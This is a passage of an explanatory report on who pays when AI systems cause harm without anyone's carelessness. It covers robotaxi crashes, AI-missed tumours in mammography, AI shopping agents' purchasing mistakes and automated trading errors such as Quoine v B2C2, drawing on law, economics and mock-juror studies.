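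The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to install recorders, because proof that the operator was careless ends their liability. Under comparative fault, they would look for carelessness by the victim too. Guerra and colleagues consider this an advantage, since manufacturers can document carelessness better than victims can. The cyclist on the one-lane street might disagree, because the company that holds the logs would have a $40,000 incentive to find fault with the cyclist's riding.

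The argument assumes that courts judge care accurately and that manufacturers compete. The model also treats everyone who builds the robot as a single company. The rule covers harm from the robot's decisions but not from failed brakes. For a fully driverless vehicle with no operator, the rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless. On the one-lane street, the manufacturer would presumably owe the driver $60,000 as well as the cyclist's $40,000, whereas Germany's division by operating risk would usually leave the driver with part of the loss. Guerra and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that nobody could yet observe their rule in practice.

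Sometimes liability should give someone other than the manufacturer a reason to take care. *Liability or No Liability?* (Parisi 2023) extends the rule to others who control a risk, such as a company that maintains a toll road. On the one-lane street, the cheapest precaution may be a sign giving one direction priority, which only the city can put up. If the manufacturer bears the whole residual loss, the city has no financial reason to install the sign unless the manufacturer offers to pay for it.

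### When manufacturers don't compete

Few companies run robotaxis, so it matters whether a model assumes competition. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, model a monopoly that sells robots with an autonomous mode and a human-driven mode. In their model, the monopoly maintains the robots properly and users take proper care, whether each faces negligence or strict liability. But the monopoly may spend too much or too little on research under any combination of the two rules, and no combination is consistently best. They conclude that governments need other tools to deal with market power.

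*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds a similarly mixed result for a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. Liability directly increases the supplier's investment in safety but also indirectly reduces it, presumably because higher costs mean fewer sales over which to spread the spending. In one case the two effects leave investment unchanged, and the supplier charges its customers more.

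Passing the cost of damages on to customers doesn't necessarily remove a company's incentive to reduce them. In the research example, a robotaxi company that charged passengers for its expected damages could cut those damages by $500 and charge less than its rivals. A company without rivals has less reason to cut damages, although it could keep the saving as profit.

### Shavell's rule: damages paid to the state

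Shavell argues that even strict liability won't prevent enough accidents once most vehicles are fully autonomous. Suppose two such vehicles collide and each owner loses $25,000. Under strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, so each still bears only $25,000 of the collision's $50,000 cost to society, the same as with no liability at all.

In Shavell's example, two owners' vehicles come close enough to collide 50 times a year, with a 0.3% chance of an accident each time. One owner could spend another $1,000 on a safer vehicle and reduce that chance to 0.25%. This would prevent 0.025 accidents a year on average and save society $1,250. But the owner would save only $625 and so wouldn't buy the safer vehicle. Owners would also travel too much, because an extra 1,000 miles would add $750 to society's accident costs but only $375 to the owner's.

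Making manufacturers strictly liable doesn't help in this model. They would charge owners a fee per mile to cover the damages, and the owners, who would receive compensation for their own losses, would again face only half the cost of each collision.

Shavell proposes that each side pay damages to the state instead of to the other side. Each owner then bears their own $25,000 loss and pays $25,000 for the other's, so each faces the full $50,000 and has reason to buy the safer vehicle. The state could instead collect from manufacturers, who would pass the charge on by the mile.

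This differs from the research example, in which strict liability did make the company act, because the injured cyclist there had bought nothing from the company. In Shavell's model, owners buy the vehicles that might hurt them and know how safe each one is, so they demand some safety even when nobody is liable. Guerra and colleagues assume that buyers can't judge a robot's safety. If they are right, strict liability should improve on no liability even between two vehicles. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability with a defence for the victim's carelessness may work tolerably well when one side suffers most of the harm, as a cyclist usually does.

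If the law applied the rule to everyone, it would have strange results on the one-lane street. The robotaxi company would pay the state $100,000. The driver would bear the $60,000 loss and pay $40,000 for the cyclist's injury. The injured cyclist would bear $40,000 and owe another $60,000. Lawmakers could exempt cyclists, but Shavell notes that mixing rules would weaken some of the incentives.

Shavell would rely on first-party insurance to compensate victims, arguing that it is cheaper than the courts, but that wouldn't help a cyclist who has no such insurance. People would also have a reason to hide accidents from the state. Shavell thinks electronic records would prevent this for autonomous vehicles, but doubts whether the rule would suit accidents that leave no record. Guerra and colleagues add that victims who can't keep the damages have little reason to sue. Wagner calls the idea "outlandish"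 and thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it, but takes no position on whether the economics is sound.

### A game between drivers, a manufacturer and a lawmaker

Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, study the decades when both kinds of vehicle share the road. In their model, a lawmaker first decides how strict to be with humans and machines. A single manufacturer then chooses the quality of its vehicles' sensors, and human drivers choose how carefully to drive. The manufacturer and the drivers each weigh the cost of care against their share of crash losses.

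Unlike the comparative fault that juries apply, their formula can divide a loss even when both sides were more careful than the law required. Each side's share depends on its legal standard of care (σ) divided by the care it actually took (c):

driver's share = (σ₁ ÷ c₁) ÷ (σ₁ ÷ c₁ + σ₂ ÷ c₂)

Suppose the driver's standard of care is 1 and the driver's actual care is 1.2, while the machine's standard is 2 and its actual care is 3. Dividing each standard by the care taken gives 0.83 for the driver and 0.67 for the machine. The formula splits the loss in proportion to these ratios, so the driver bears 56% and the manufacturer 44%. The driver bears more because the driver exceeded the standard by only 20%, while the machine exceeded its standard by 50%. To use the formula, a court would have to express care as a number, and no one has a reliable way to do that.

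Di and colleagues simulated what happens as automated vehicles become more common. Human drivers took less care around automated vehicles than around each other. Their care kept falling until about 70% of vehicles were automated, and then rose slightly. Economists call it *moral hazard* when people take more risks because somebody else reduces or bears the danger. Here, the manufacturer had fitted better sensors, and the drivers took advantage of them. Total crashes still fell, as did the combined cost of crashes and care, because the added safety of the automated vehicles outweighed the drivers' reduced care.

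In the simulation, the lawmaker did best by being stricter with human drivers while they were the majority and with machines after that. But when the manufacturer mainly prioritized saving money on sensors, crashes became more frequent as automation spread, until about 40% of vehicles were automated.

These results come from a mathematical model rather than from observing drivers. Di and colleagues chose the parameters partly to make sure the game had a single solution, and assumed that drivers always know whether they are facing a machine. When they tried to match the model to real crash rates, they also gave the human rate, 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, as 0.08 instead of about 0.008. The model is useful for showing that safer machines can make people less careful without making roads more dangerous, but it can't predict whether that will happen.

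### How people behave around automated vehicles

Several studies of real traffic fit the prediction that people take less care. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they met an automated vehicle. The experimenters thought the drivers were exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving. Waymo's public recordings also show drivers following its vehicles more closely than they follow other cars.

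But following closely isn't always careless. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews evidence that drivers behind automated vehicles keep shorter gaps but drive more smoothly and have more time before a collision. The 2026 paper cites a study in which they drove less smoothly. Another study in the 2024 review attributes the drivers' behaviour to their trust in the technology, not to how the vehicle drives. The recordings may not be representative either. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared that dataset with independently collected data and found that the behaviour in the independent data fell outside the range the dataset covers.

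The IIHS crash study found no sign that drivers rear-end robotaxis more often than they rear-end ordinary cars, so perhaps drivers can safely follow a robotaxi more closely because it brakes predictably.

People also differ in how they respond to automated vehicles. In a web-based experiment with 36 drivers, Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, found that aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to behave aggressively towards automated vehicles and felt more anxious around them. Pedestrians surveyed in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* said they would be more cautious around automated vehicles in most situations. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour on the street, but these at least suggest that not everyone takes advantage of an automated vehicle's caution.

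None of these studies compares behaviour under different liability rules. The closest evidence comes from motor insurance. Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, used sensor data to measure how often drivers held a phone at the wheel. Holding a phone made accidents more likely, but drivers didn't do it more or less when their insurance cover changed. If drivers ignore the financial consequences of something this dangerous, they probably won't drive differently because a new law changes who pays for accidents that are nobody's fault. A manufacturer deciding whether to spend $300 on research is much more likely to consider the financial consequences.

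## Medicine: a careful clinician, a sound tool and an injured patient

Hospitals use AI to help read scans, and some patients will be harmed even though the doctor and the software both did their work properly. Like the cyclist on the one-lane street, such a patient can't show that anyone was careless. The accident is different, though, because the doctor and the software both misread the patient's scan rather than each other.

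### The missed tumour

A patient has a routine mammogram. An AI tool rates the images as normal, and a radiologist who follows accepted practice agrees. A year later, a second mammogram shows a tumour, and specialists who re-examine the first can see a faint trace of it. The delay costs the patient $300,000 in extra treatment and lost earnings.

The hospital could have predicted that the tool would miss somebody's cancer. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 93% for one mammography system, meaning it finds 93 of every 100 cancers. Suppose the tool in this example is as good, its developer publishes the figure, and six in every 1,000 people screened have cancer. Among 10,000 people screened, the tool would find about 56 of the 60 cancers and miss about four, and nobody could tell in advance which ones it would miss.

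In England, a claim against the radiologist would depend on the *Bolam* test, under which doctors aren't negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a clinician who reasonably relied on an AI output that turned out to be wrong. The defendant will argue there was no breach of duty, and if the court agrees, the claim fails.

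The patient could sue the tool's developer instead. In Britain, software supplied on its own probably isn't a product, although Clyde & Co thinks that AI built into radiology equipment might be. Even where the law treats the tool as a product, the patient may struggle to show that it was defective, because it missed no more tumours than its developer said it would. The patient could argue that the developer should have chosen a more sensitive setting. But if that setting would find one more cancer among the 10,000 people and send another 300 healthy ones for biopsies and further scans, the developer could reasonably have rejected it.

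Even a patient who proves carelessness has to show that an earlier diagnosis would probably have changed the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. He received no damages, because he probably would not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

An English hospital might still have to pay, because it owes patients a duty that it can't delegate. It's unclear whether that duty covers this case, since a hospital doesn't promise to find every tumour. If it doesn't, the patient bears the $300,000, except for whatever their own insurance or a public health service pays.

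### Two readers of one image

A second reader is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the tool misses 7% of cancers and the radiologist, working alone, misses 13%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 0.9% of cancers (7% of 13%). If the radiologist accepted every normal result, both would miss 7%. The true figure is probably in between, because faint tumours are hard for both to find and because people tend to trust a machine's answer too readily (*automation bias*).

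Either the radiologist or the tool could have prevented the harm, just as either vehicle could have waited on the one-lane street. But the radiologist decides last, knowing what the tool found, and tends to get the blame. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

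The patient took no part in the decision and may not know that the hospital used AI, so the patient's own carelessness is not an issue. But the patient's case for compensation is weaker than the cyclist's in one respect. The patient came to the hospital to be screened, and the tool lowered the chance of a missed tumour, whereas the cyclist gets nothing from the robotaxi company's business.

Medicine also differs from the road because the hospital and the vendor, unlike the driver and the robotaxi company, have a contract. They can agree beforehand who will pay if a patient sues. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in an Alabama case about a death after heart screening, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a liability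 framework that targets the clauses vendors use to pass patients' claims on to their customers (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, advises hospitals to secure a clear right to recover from the manufacturer.

These contracts matter a great deal when a patient has a good claim. In the missed-tumour case, nobody owes the patient compensation, so a promise to cover the hospital's liability helps neither the patient nor the hospital.

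### Following, overriding or not using the tool

A radiologist can't avoid a finding of negligence just by pointing out that the tool gave the same answer. Clyde & Co explains that professionals risk being found negligent if they don't understand a tool well enough or don't oversee its output. If the hospital's records showed that the radiologist had the images open for only four seconds, the patient would have a much stronger case.

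Overriding the tool isn't automatically negligent either, even if the tool is more accurate on average, because the doctor has information about one patient and the average covers thousands. NHS Resolution tells clinicians to record why they followed or rejected a recommendation. Still, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for disregarding advice that was correct.

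Doctors who don't use AI are safe for now, according to the same review, because its use is not yet customary. That could change, and the UK taskforce's statement gives the example of a radiologist whom patients might one day criticise for not using an effective tool. The patient would also have to show that the tool would probably have found the missed tumour. Clyde & Co warns that it may be hard to reconstruct what the tool would have found, though a hospital that kept the images and the same version of the software could presumably run the test again. If courts come to expect AI, a patient whose doctor missed a tumour without the tool might recover in full, while one whose doctor missed it with the tool would still get nothing.

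Hospitals have their own duties to choose suitable tools, train staff and watch for *drift*, a change in a tool's performance over time. Suppose a hospital buys new scanners, the tool's miss rate rises from 7% to 15%, and nobody checks. The hospital has been careless, but seven of every 15 missed patients would have been missed anyway. The chance that the carelessness harmed any one of them is 8 in 15, or 53%, just above the 50% that a civil claim requires. If the miss rate had risen only to 13%, the chance would have been 46%, and every patient would have lost without better evidence.

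### What mock jurors think of the doctor

Several experiments have asked ordinary people to judge doctors who used AI. The earliest concerned a chemotherapy dose rather than a missed diagnosis. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read one of four versions of a case about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

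Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants, German adults and doctors at four German hospitals. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so the doctors' views are probably a better guide to a German case than the public's. The average ratings were:

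| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The top row is closest to the missed-tumour case, since the radiologist followed both accepted practice and the tool. Every lay group rated the doctor in that row highest, and the German doctors rated that decision about as high as any other. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, whether the doctor accepted it made little difference to the ratings.

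Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. This may be because people had become less impressed by AI, but the question's wording also differed between the two surveys. Neither survey measured verdicts, and a rating of 5 doesn't show whether the participant would have made the doctor pay.

The radiology experiments did ask for a verdict. In a study that Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two imaginary lawsuits, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate. In the brain bleed case, these proportions sided with the patient:

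| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

When the AI had found the lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 79% sided with the patient.

The cases in the second and third rows resemble the missed tumour. Half of the participants would have held the radiologist liable even when the AI had made the same mistake, so negligence law may compensate more of these patients than its wording suggests. It would not compensate them reliably, because the participants gave individual opinions and real jurors deliberate together. If only four of 12 jurors favoured the patient at the start of deliberations, the patient would probably lose.

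The third row also shows that a published error rate can protect the doctor. Participants learned the *false omission rate*, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong, and this rate depends heavily on who was tested. For Hall's system it was 5.4%, which implies that the test images contained far more cancers than a screening clinic would see. In the example with 10,000 people, the tool might clear about 9,000 and be wrong about four, a rate of less than 0.05%. Lawyers could truthfully give jurors either figure for a tool with the same sensitivity, and nobody has tested which would help the radiologist more.

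Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the same group's 2026 experiment, in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning about a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading first without the tool should also make the radiologist's mistakes less like the AI's. But AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a second reading protects the radiologist when the AI misses the problem too, as it did with the tumour.

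In all these experiments, the AI was right whenever the imaginary doctor disagreed with it, because patients seldom sue when the doctor was right. This could mislead a doctor who remembers only the lawsuits into concluding that it is safer to agree with the AI, or to order another scan whenever it raises an alarm. Bernstein worries about the cost of those extra scans and the anxiety they cause. *Explainability matters* (2025) similarly concludes from legal theory that following the AI appears to be the safer way to limit liability.

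### Few decided cases

Real verdicts can't yet confirm any of this. Experts told Bettelheim in November 2026 that there were few established precedents on AI and malpractice in fields such as radiology, and NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care. The Alabama decision depended on the wording of the developer's licence, so it doesn't settle what happens when neither the doctor nor the tool was at fault.

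More cases are coming. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The council investigated only two of the 2025 complaints. Malpractice suits often take years and most end in a private settlement, so the first missed-tumour cases may leave no public record.

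Lawyers have good reason to bring malpractice suits against radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports on nearly 400,000 American malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors were involved in 71.3% of the cases against radiologists and 27.6% of those in other specialties. Recent payments in radiology cases averaged about $344,000.

### What malpractice insurers cover

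Malpractice insurance is liability insurance, so it pays the patient with the missed tumour nothing unless the insurer chooses to settle. It matters more in cases that jurors might decide either way.

Insurers have been slow to mention AI in these policies. As of December 2023, they had not yet revised the policies to address AI, according to Covington's *AI brings new insurance concerns for healthcare providers* (2023). In October 2025 The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no AI exclusion and would still defend a doctor if AI had played a part in a claim. Some policies distinguish between tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and experimental ones. In Britain, the law firm Browne Jacobson advises clinicians to tell their insurers that they use AI, to make sure they are covered (*Damned if they do, damned if they don’t*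 (2026)). NHS Resolution's scheme covers staff even if they use a tool without approval, but it won't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

Exclusions are spreading faster in the policies that vendors and hospitals hold alongside malpractice cover. Fenwick, a law firm, describes insurers adding them to cyber and technology policies. Since January 2026, general liability insurers in the US have also been able to use standard wording that excludes injuries arising from generative AI, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. That wording might exclude injuries involving a chatbot that suggests diagnoses, but probably not those involving a tool that only scores mammograms. These gaps could be expensive because one injury can lead to claims under several policies. Insurance Business' *AI creates new insurance risks for digital health firms* reports that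 53% of digital health firms now buy a single policy for several kinds of risk, up from 40% in 2024.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has already bought malpractice insurance, according to Tanner (2026) in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*.

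Patients would be worse off if legislators adopted only the first half of the AMA's proposal. The careful radiologist owes nothing under existing law, so the shield would mainly block claims that a sympathetic jury might have allowed. The patient with the missed tumour would benefit only if the developer or the hospital had to pay even without proof of a defect or carelessness.

### Patient insurance in the Nordic countries

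Sweden introduced no-fault patient insurance in 1975 and made it compulsory for healthcare providers from 1997. Denmark, Finland and Norway have similar laws. Patients apply to an insurer or a public body. They need more than a bad outcome to qualify, and the usual test is whether the injury was avoidable.

In Sweden, assessors compare the care with what an experienced specialist in the field would have done, which is a higher standard than ordinary competence. For injuries from treatment, they may also use hindsight. If another available method would have met the patient's needs with less risk, the patient can receive compensation even though the doctor's choice looked right at the time. For diagnoses, however, assessors consider only the signs that were observable when the doctor made the diagnosis. The patient with the missed tumour would therefore receive compensation only if an experienced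 breast radiologist would have recognised the faint trace on the first mammogram.

Danish law has two further rules that don't depend on anyone's conduct. Under the first, patients can recover compensation for infections and other complications that are more serious than they should reasonably have to endure, given how ill they were and how rare the complication is. This rule fits injuries caused by an examination or treatment, and would be hard to apply to a tumour that was there before the mammogram. The second rule covers harm from a defect or failure in medical equipment. The patient could argue that a tool fails whenever it misses a tumour, and the insurer would reply that it performed as its developer had said it would. German courts face much the same question when a robotaxi's software makes a sensible prediction that turns out wrong.

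### Vaccine injuries and birth injuries

American schemes instead define the event in advance. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which inspired the 2019 proposal for autonomous vehicles, uses a table of vaccines, injuries and time limits, with entries such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccine. If the injury and its timing match the table and the harm was lasting or otherwise serious enough, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. People with other injuries must prove that the vaccine caused them. No claimant has to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

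Virginia and Florida created funds for birth injuries in the late 1980s, when obstetricians were struggling to find affordable insurance. Florida's fund covers injury to a baby's brain or spinal cord from lack of oxygen or mechanical force during labour, delivery or resuscitation just afterwards. The injury must leave the child permanently and substantially impaired, both mentally and physically. A baby who isn't a twin or other multiple must also have weighed at least 2,500 grams at birth, so the family of a 2,450-gram baby with the same injury has to sue for compensation. Doctors and hospitals pay into the fund, and families it covers mostly lose the right to sue them.

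A similar fund for missed tumours could pay whenever a cancer appears within a year of a scan that both the doctor and the tool had cleared. Radiologists already track such *interval cancers*, but some grow so fast that they were not visible on the earlier scan. The fund would either pay those patients too or ask an expert to re-examine the old images, and that review would bring back much of the Nordic test. The fund would also have to separate the harm caused by the delay from the harm the cancer would have done anyway, a problem that seldom arises with a healthy child who reacts to a vaccine.

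The compensation itself might be affordable. If radiologists caught none of the tumours the tool missed, and each miss cost the patient $300,000, the four patients affected among 10,000 would lose $1.2 million in total. A charge of $120 per mammogram would cover that. The real figure should be lower, because radiologists catch some of those tumours and some delays do little harm.

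## Finance: payments and trades made jointly by people and AI agents

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing or a trading program sells at the wrong price, the harm is usually only financial, unlike the physical injury a patient suffers when a tool misses a tumour. Financial losses are easier to reverse than injuries, but it is often harder to win compensation for them in court.

### The wrong coffee

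A customer tells an AI agent, which can place and pay for orders, to buy "the usual" coffee for no more than $150. The customer has bought the same dark roast for years, but the last two orders were for decaf because a relative was staying. The agent goes by the latest orders and buys $120 of decaf. The merchant ships it the same day and doesn't accept returns of food, so the customer is left with coffee they have no use for.

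As on the one-lane street, the expectations were mismatched. Anyone who knew the household would have understood the instruction, but a stranger might well have relied on the latest orders. PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution* includes an easier example from a Visa executive, in which a shopper asks for a blue bag and the agent buys a black one. It is easier because that agent failed to follow a plain instruction, whereas the coffee agent followed a vague one sensibly.

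### Who bears the $120

If the customer paid by debit card in the United States, Regulation E protects them against transfers made by someone without authority. But consumers who give their card to a relative are liable for whatever the relative spends, even beyond the agreed limit, until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and treats the customer's position against the bank as largely settled. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) treats it as less settled, because regulators haven't said whether an AI agent counts as a person with authority. The coffee customer would probably lose either way, since the agent bought coffee and stayed under $150.

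Regulation Z lets credit cardholders dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some people who merely dislike an agent's choice to claim one of these grounds. The merchant can reply that it sent exactly what the agent ordered. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, thinks merchants can often win such disputes, but each one costs money to fight. If contesting a $120 charge costs $70 in staff time and the merchant expects to win half of these disputes, it saves $10 on average by giving up and bearing the loss.

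British customers have a simpler remedy. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Food that spoils quickly is an exception, but coffee keeps for months, so the customer could probably return it and lose only the postage.

Goodwin considers it unsettled whether the company that provides the agent is liable to the user, and expects the answer to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. A court could reasonably imply a condition that the ticket must be usable, but it would be harder to imply one that "the usual" excludes the last two orders. The provider's standard terms may exclude such claims anyway, a problem that also arises with coding agents.

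### What the card networks and lawmakers have done

Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make cardholders responsible for anything an agent provider does, according to Chargeflow. TinyFish's earlier *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes Visa's wording: "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Providers must verify the customer's identity, keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days and use only criteria that the cardholder has defined. The coffee customer could argue that the agent broke the last of these rules by working out "the usual" from old orders. Visa's rules add no dispute procedure for such arguments, but Goodwin notes that complying with network rules doesn't protect a provider from its customers' claims.

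Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. Mastercard has instead developed a tamper-resistant record of what the customer authorised. Such a record would settle many disputes about spending limits. It would add little in the coffee case, where nobody disputes that the customer authorised "the usual" with a $150 limit.

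American Express has gone furthest towards covering losses regardless of fault. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that the company has committed to cover erroneous purchases by registered AI agents. Suresh points out that this protects the cardholder but doesn't settle what losses the merchant has to absorb.

Another approach is to ask the customer first. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some American subscribers on 13 November 2026, requires users to approve each payment, for example with Face ID. A customer who read the screen would notice the word "decaf", and one who approved the payment without reading would have a weaker complaint than one who was never asked. OpenAI also plans to allow pre-approved purchases, which would bring back the original problem.

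The European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act two days before that launch. Under it, consumers would choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, only some or none, and would keep their consumer rights whichever they chose. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that it wasn't the time for new laws on AI agents, but he warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

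For now, the loss depends heavily on how the customer paid:

| Payment | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| US debit card | Customer |
| US credit card | Merchant if it gives up or loses the dispute, otherwise the customer |
| American Express, registered agent | American Express, if its commitment covers this kind of mistake |
| Online purchase in Britain, returned in time | Merchant, apart from the return postage |
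| Stablecoin (a digital token tied to a currency) | Customer |

The last row covers systems such as Coinbase's x402, which lets an agent pay a website instantly. FBT Gibbons explains that x402 gives nobody a right to reverse a payment.

### Quoine v B2C2

Automated trading led to a much larger dispute in 2017. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and one of its programs placed orders on it based on prices elsewhere. After Quoine failed to update part of its systems, that program stopped placing new orders, and few offers remained on the exchange. Quoine's software then wrongly calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. It bought ether for them with their bitcoin, at the best price on offer.

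The trading firm B2C2 used a program that normally set its prices from other orders on the exchange. When the program found too few orders, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when they were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. The Singapore Court of Appeal upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract (RPC, *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, 2021).

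A contract normally stands even if it is a bad bargain for one side. Quoine relied on *unilateral mistake*, under which a court can undo a contract if one side was fundamentally mistaken and the other knew it, or in some cases should have known it and took unfair advantage. But no human on either side was thinking about the price when the programs traded. Four of the five judges therefore considered what B2C2's programmer had known from the time the program was written until the trade. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court could have undone the trades if the programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of that.

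B2C2's programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin to protect the firm when market data ran out, and had not expected buyers to trade at that price by mistake. The customers had believed that the exchange would block such trades, which was also the wrong kind of mistake because it concerned how the exchange worked and not the terms of the trade.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have set the trades aside. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that he asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious and fundamental error. Almost anyone would have seen such an error in these trades, which were priced at 250 times the market rate.

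Only Quoine had been careless, not B2C2 or the customers. Quoine owed B2C2 damages because it had reversed the trades and returned the customers' bitcoin. If it had left the trades alone, the customers would have borne the loss unless they could recover it from Quoine.

The majority's test suits programs that always respond to the same data in the same way. The developer of an agent that learns to set its own prices may never have thought about a price of 10 bitcoin, so the test might make a trade at that price even harder to undo. Mance's test doesn't depend on what the programmer expected, so it would work equally well for both kinds of program.

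### Cancelling erroneous trades

Quoine had published a document that let it cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but the courts held that the document wasn't part of its contract with B2C2. Stock exchanges avoid that problem by putting the power to cancel trades in rules that all their members accept in advance.

On American exchanges, a member that wants a trade cancelled generally has to ask within 30 minutes. Officials compare the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. If the difference exceeds a published threshold (traditionally 3% for shares above $50 during normal hours), they can declare the trade "clearly erroneous" and cancel it, which returns the shares to the seller and the money to the buyer. They don't have to decide whether a person, a program or the exchange itself made the mistake. Automatic price limits now block many of these trades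 before they happen.

On 3 June 2024, a technical problem at the New York Stock Exchange led to trades in Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares at $185.10 each, when they were worth more than $600,000 each. The exchange cancelled those trades.

Cancelling a trade can hurt someone who has already acted on it. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $60 because of a faulty program and resells them at the market price of $100. By the time the exchange cancels the purchase, the price is $105. The trader still owes the new buyer 1,000 shares, so must buy them at $105 and loses $5,000. Exchanges therefore need to decide quickly whether to cancel a trade.

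Exchanges also refuse some requests to cancel trades. In the Berkshire case, customers of the broker Interactive Brokers ordered shares during the trading halt, apparently hoping to pay about $185 a share, and paid up to about $740,000 a share when trading resumed. The exchange let those purchases stand, and Interactive Brokers lost about $48 million, largely because it chose to absorb much of its customers' losses.

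The price test would have caught the trades on Quoine's exchange, but not the wrong coffee, which the agent bought at the normal price.

### Britain's equal split of fraud losses

In *authorised push payment* fraud, criminals trick people into sending them money, for example by posing as a builder who is owed for work. Since 7 October 2024, the British payment firm that sent the money has had to reimburse the victim, and the firm that received it has had to cover half of the reimbursement. The receiving firm must pay even if it thinks the claim doesn't qualify, according to slides in the Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 2* (2024).

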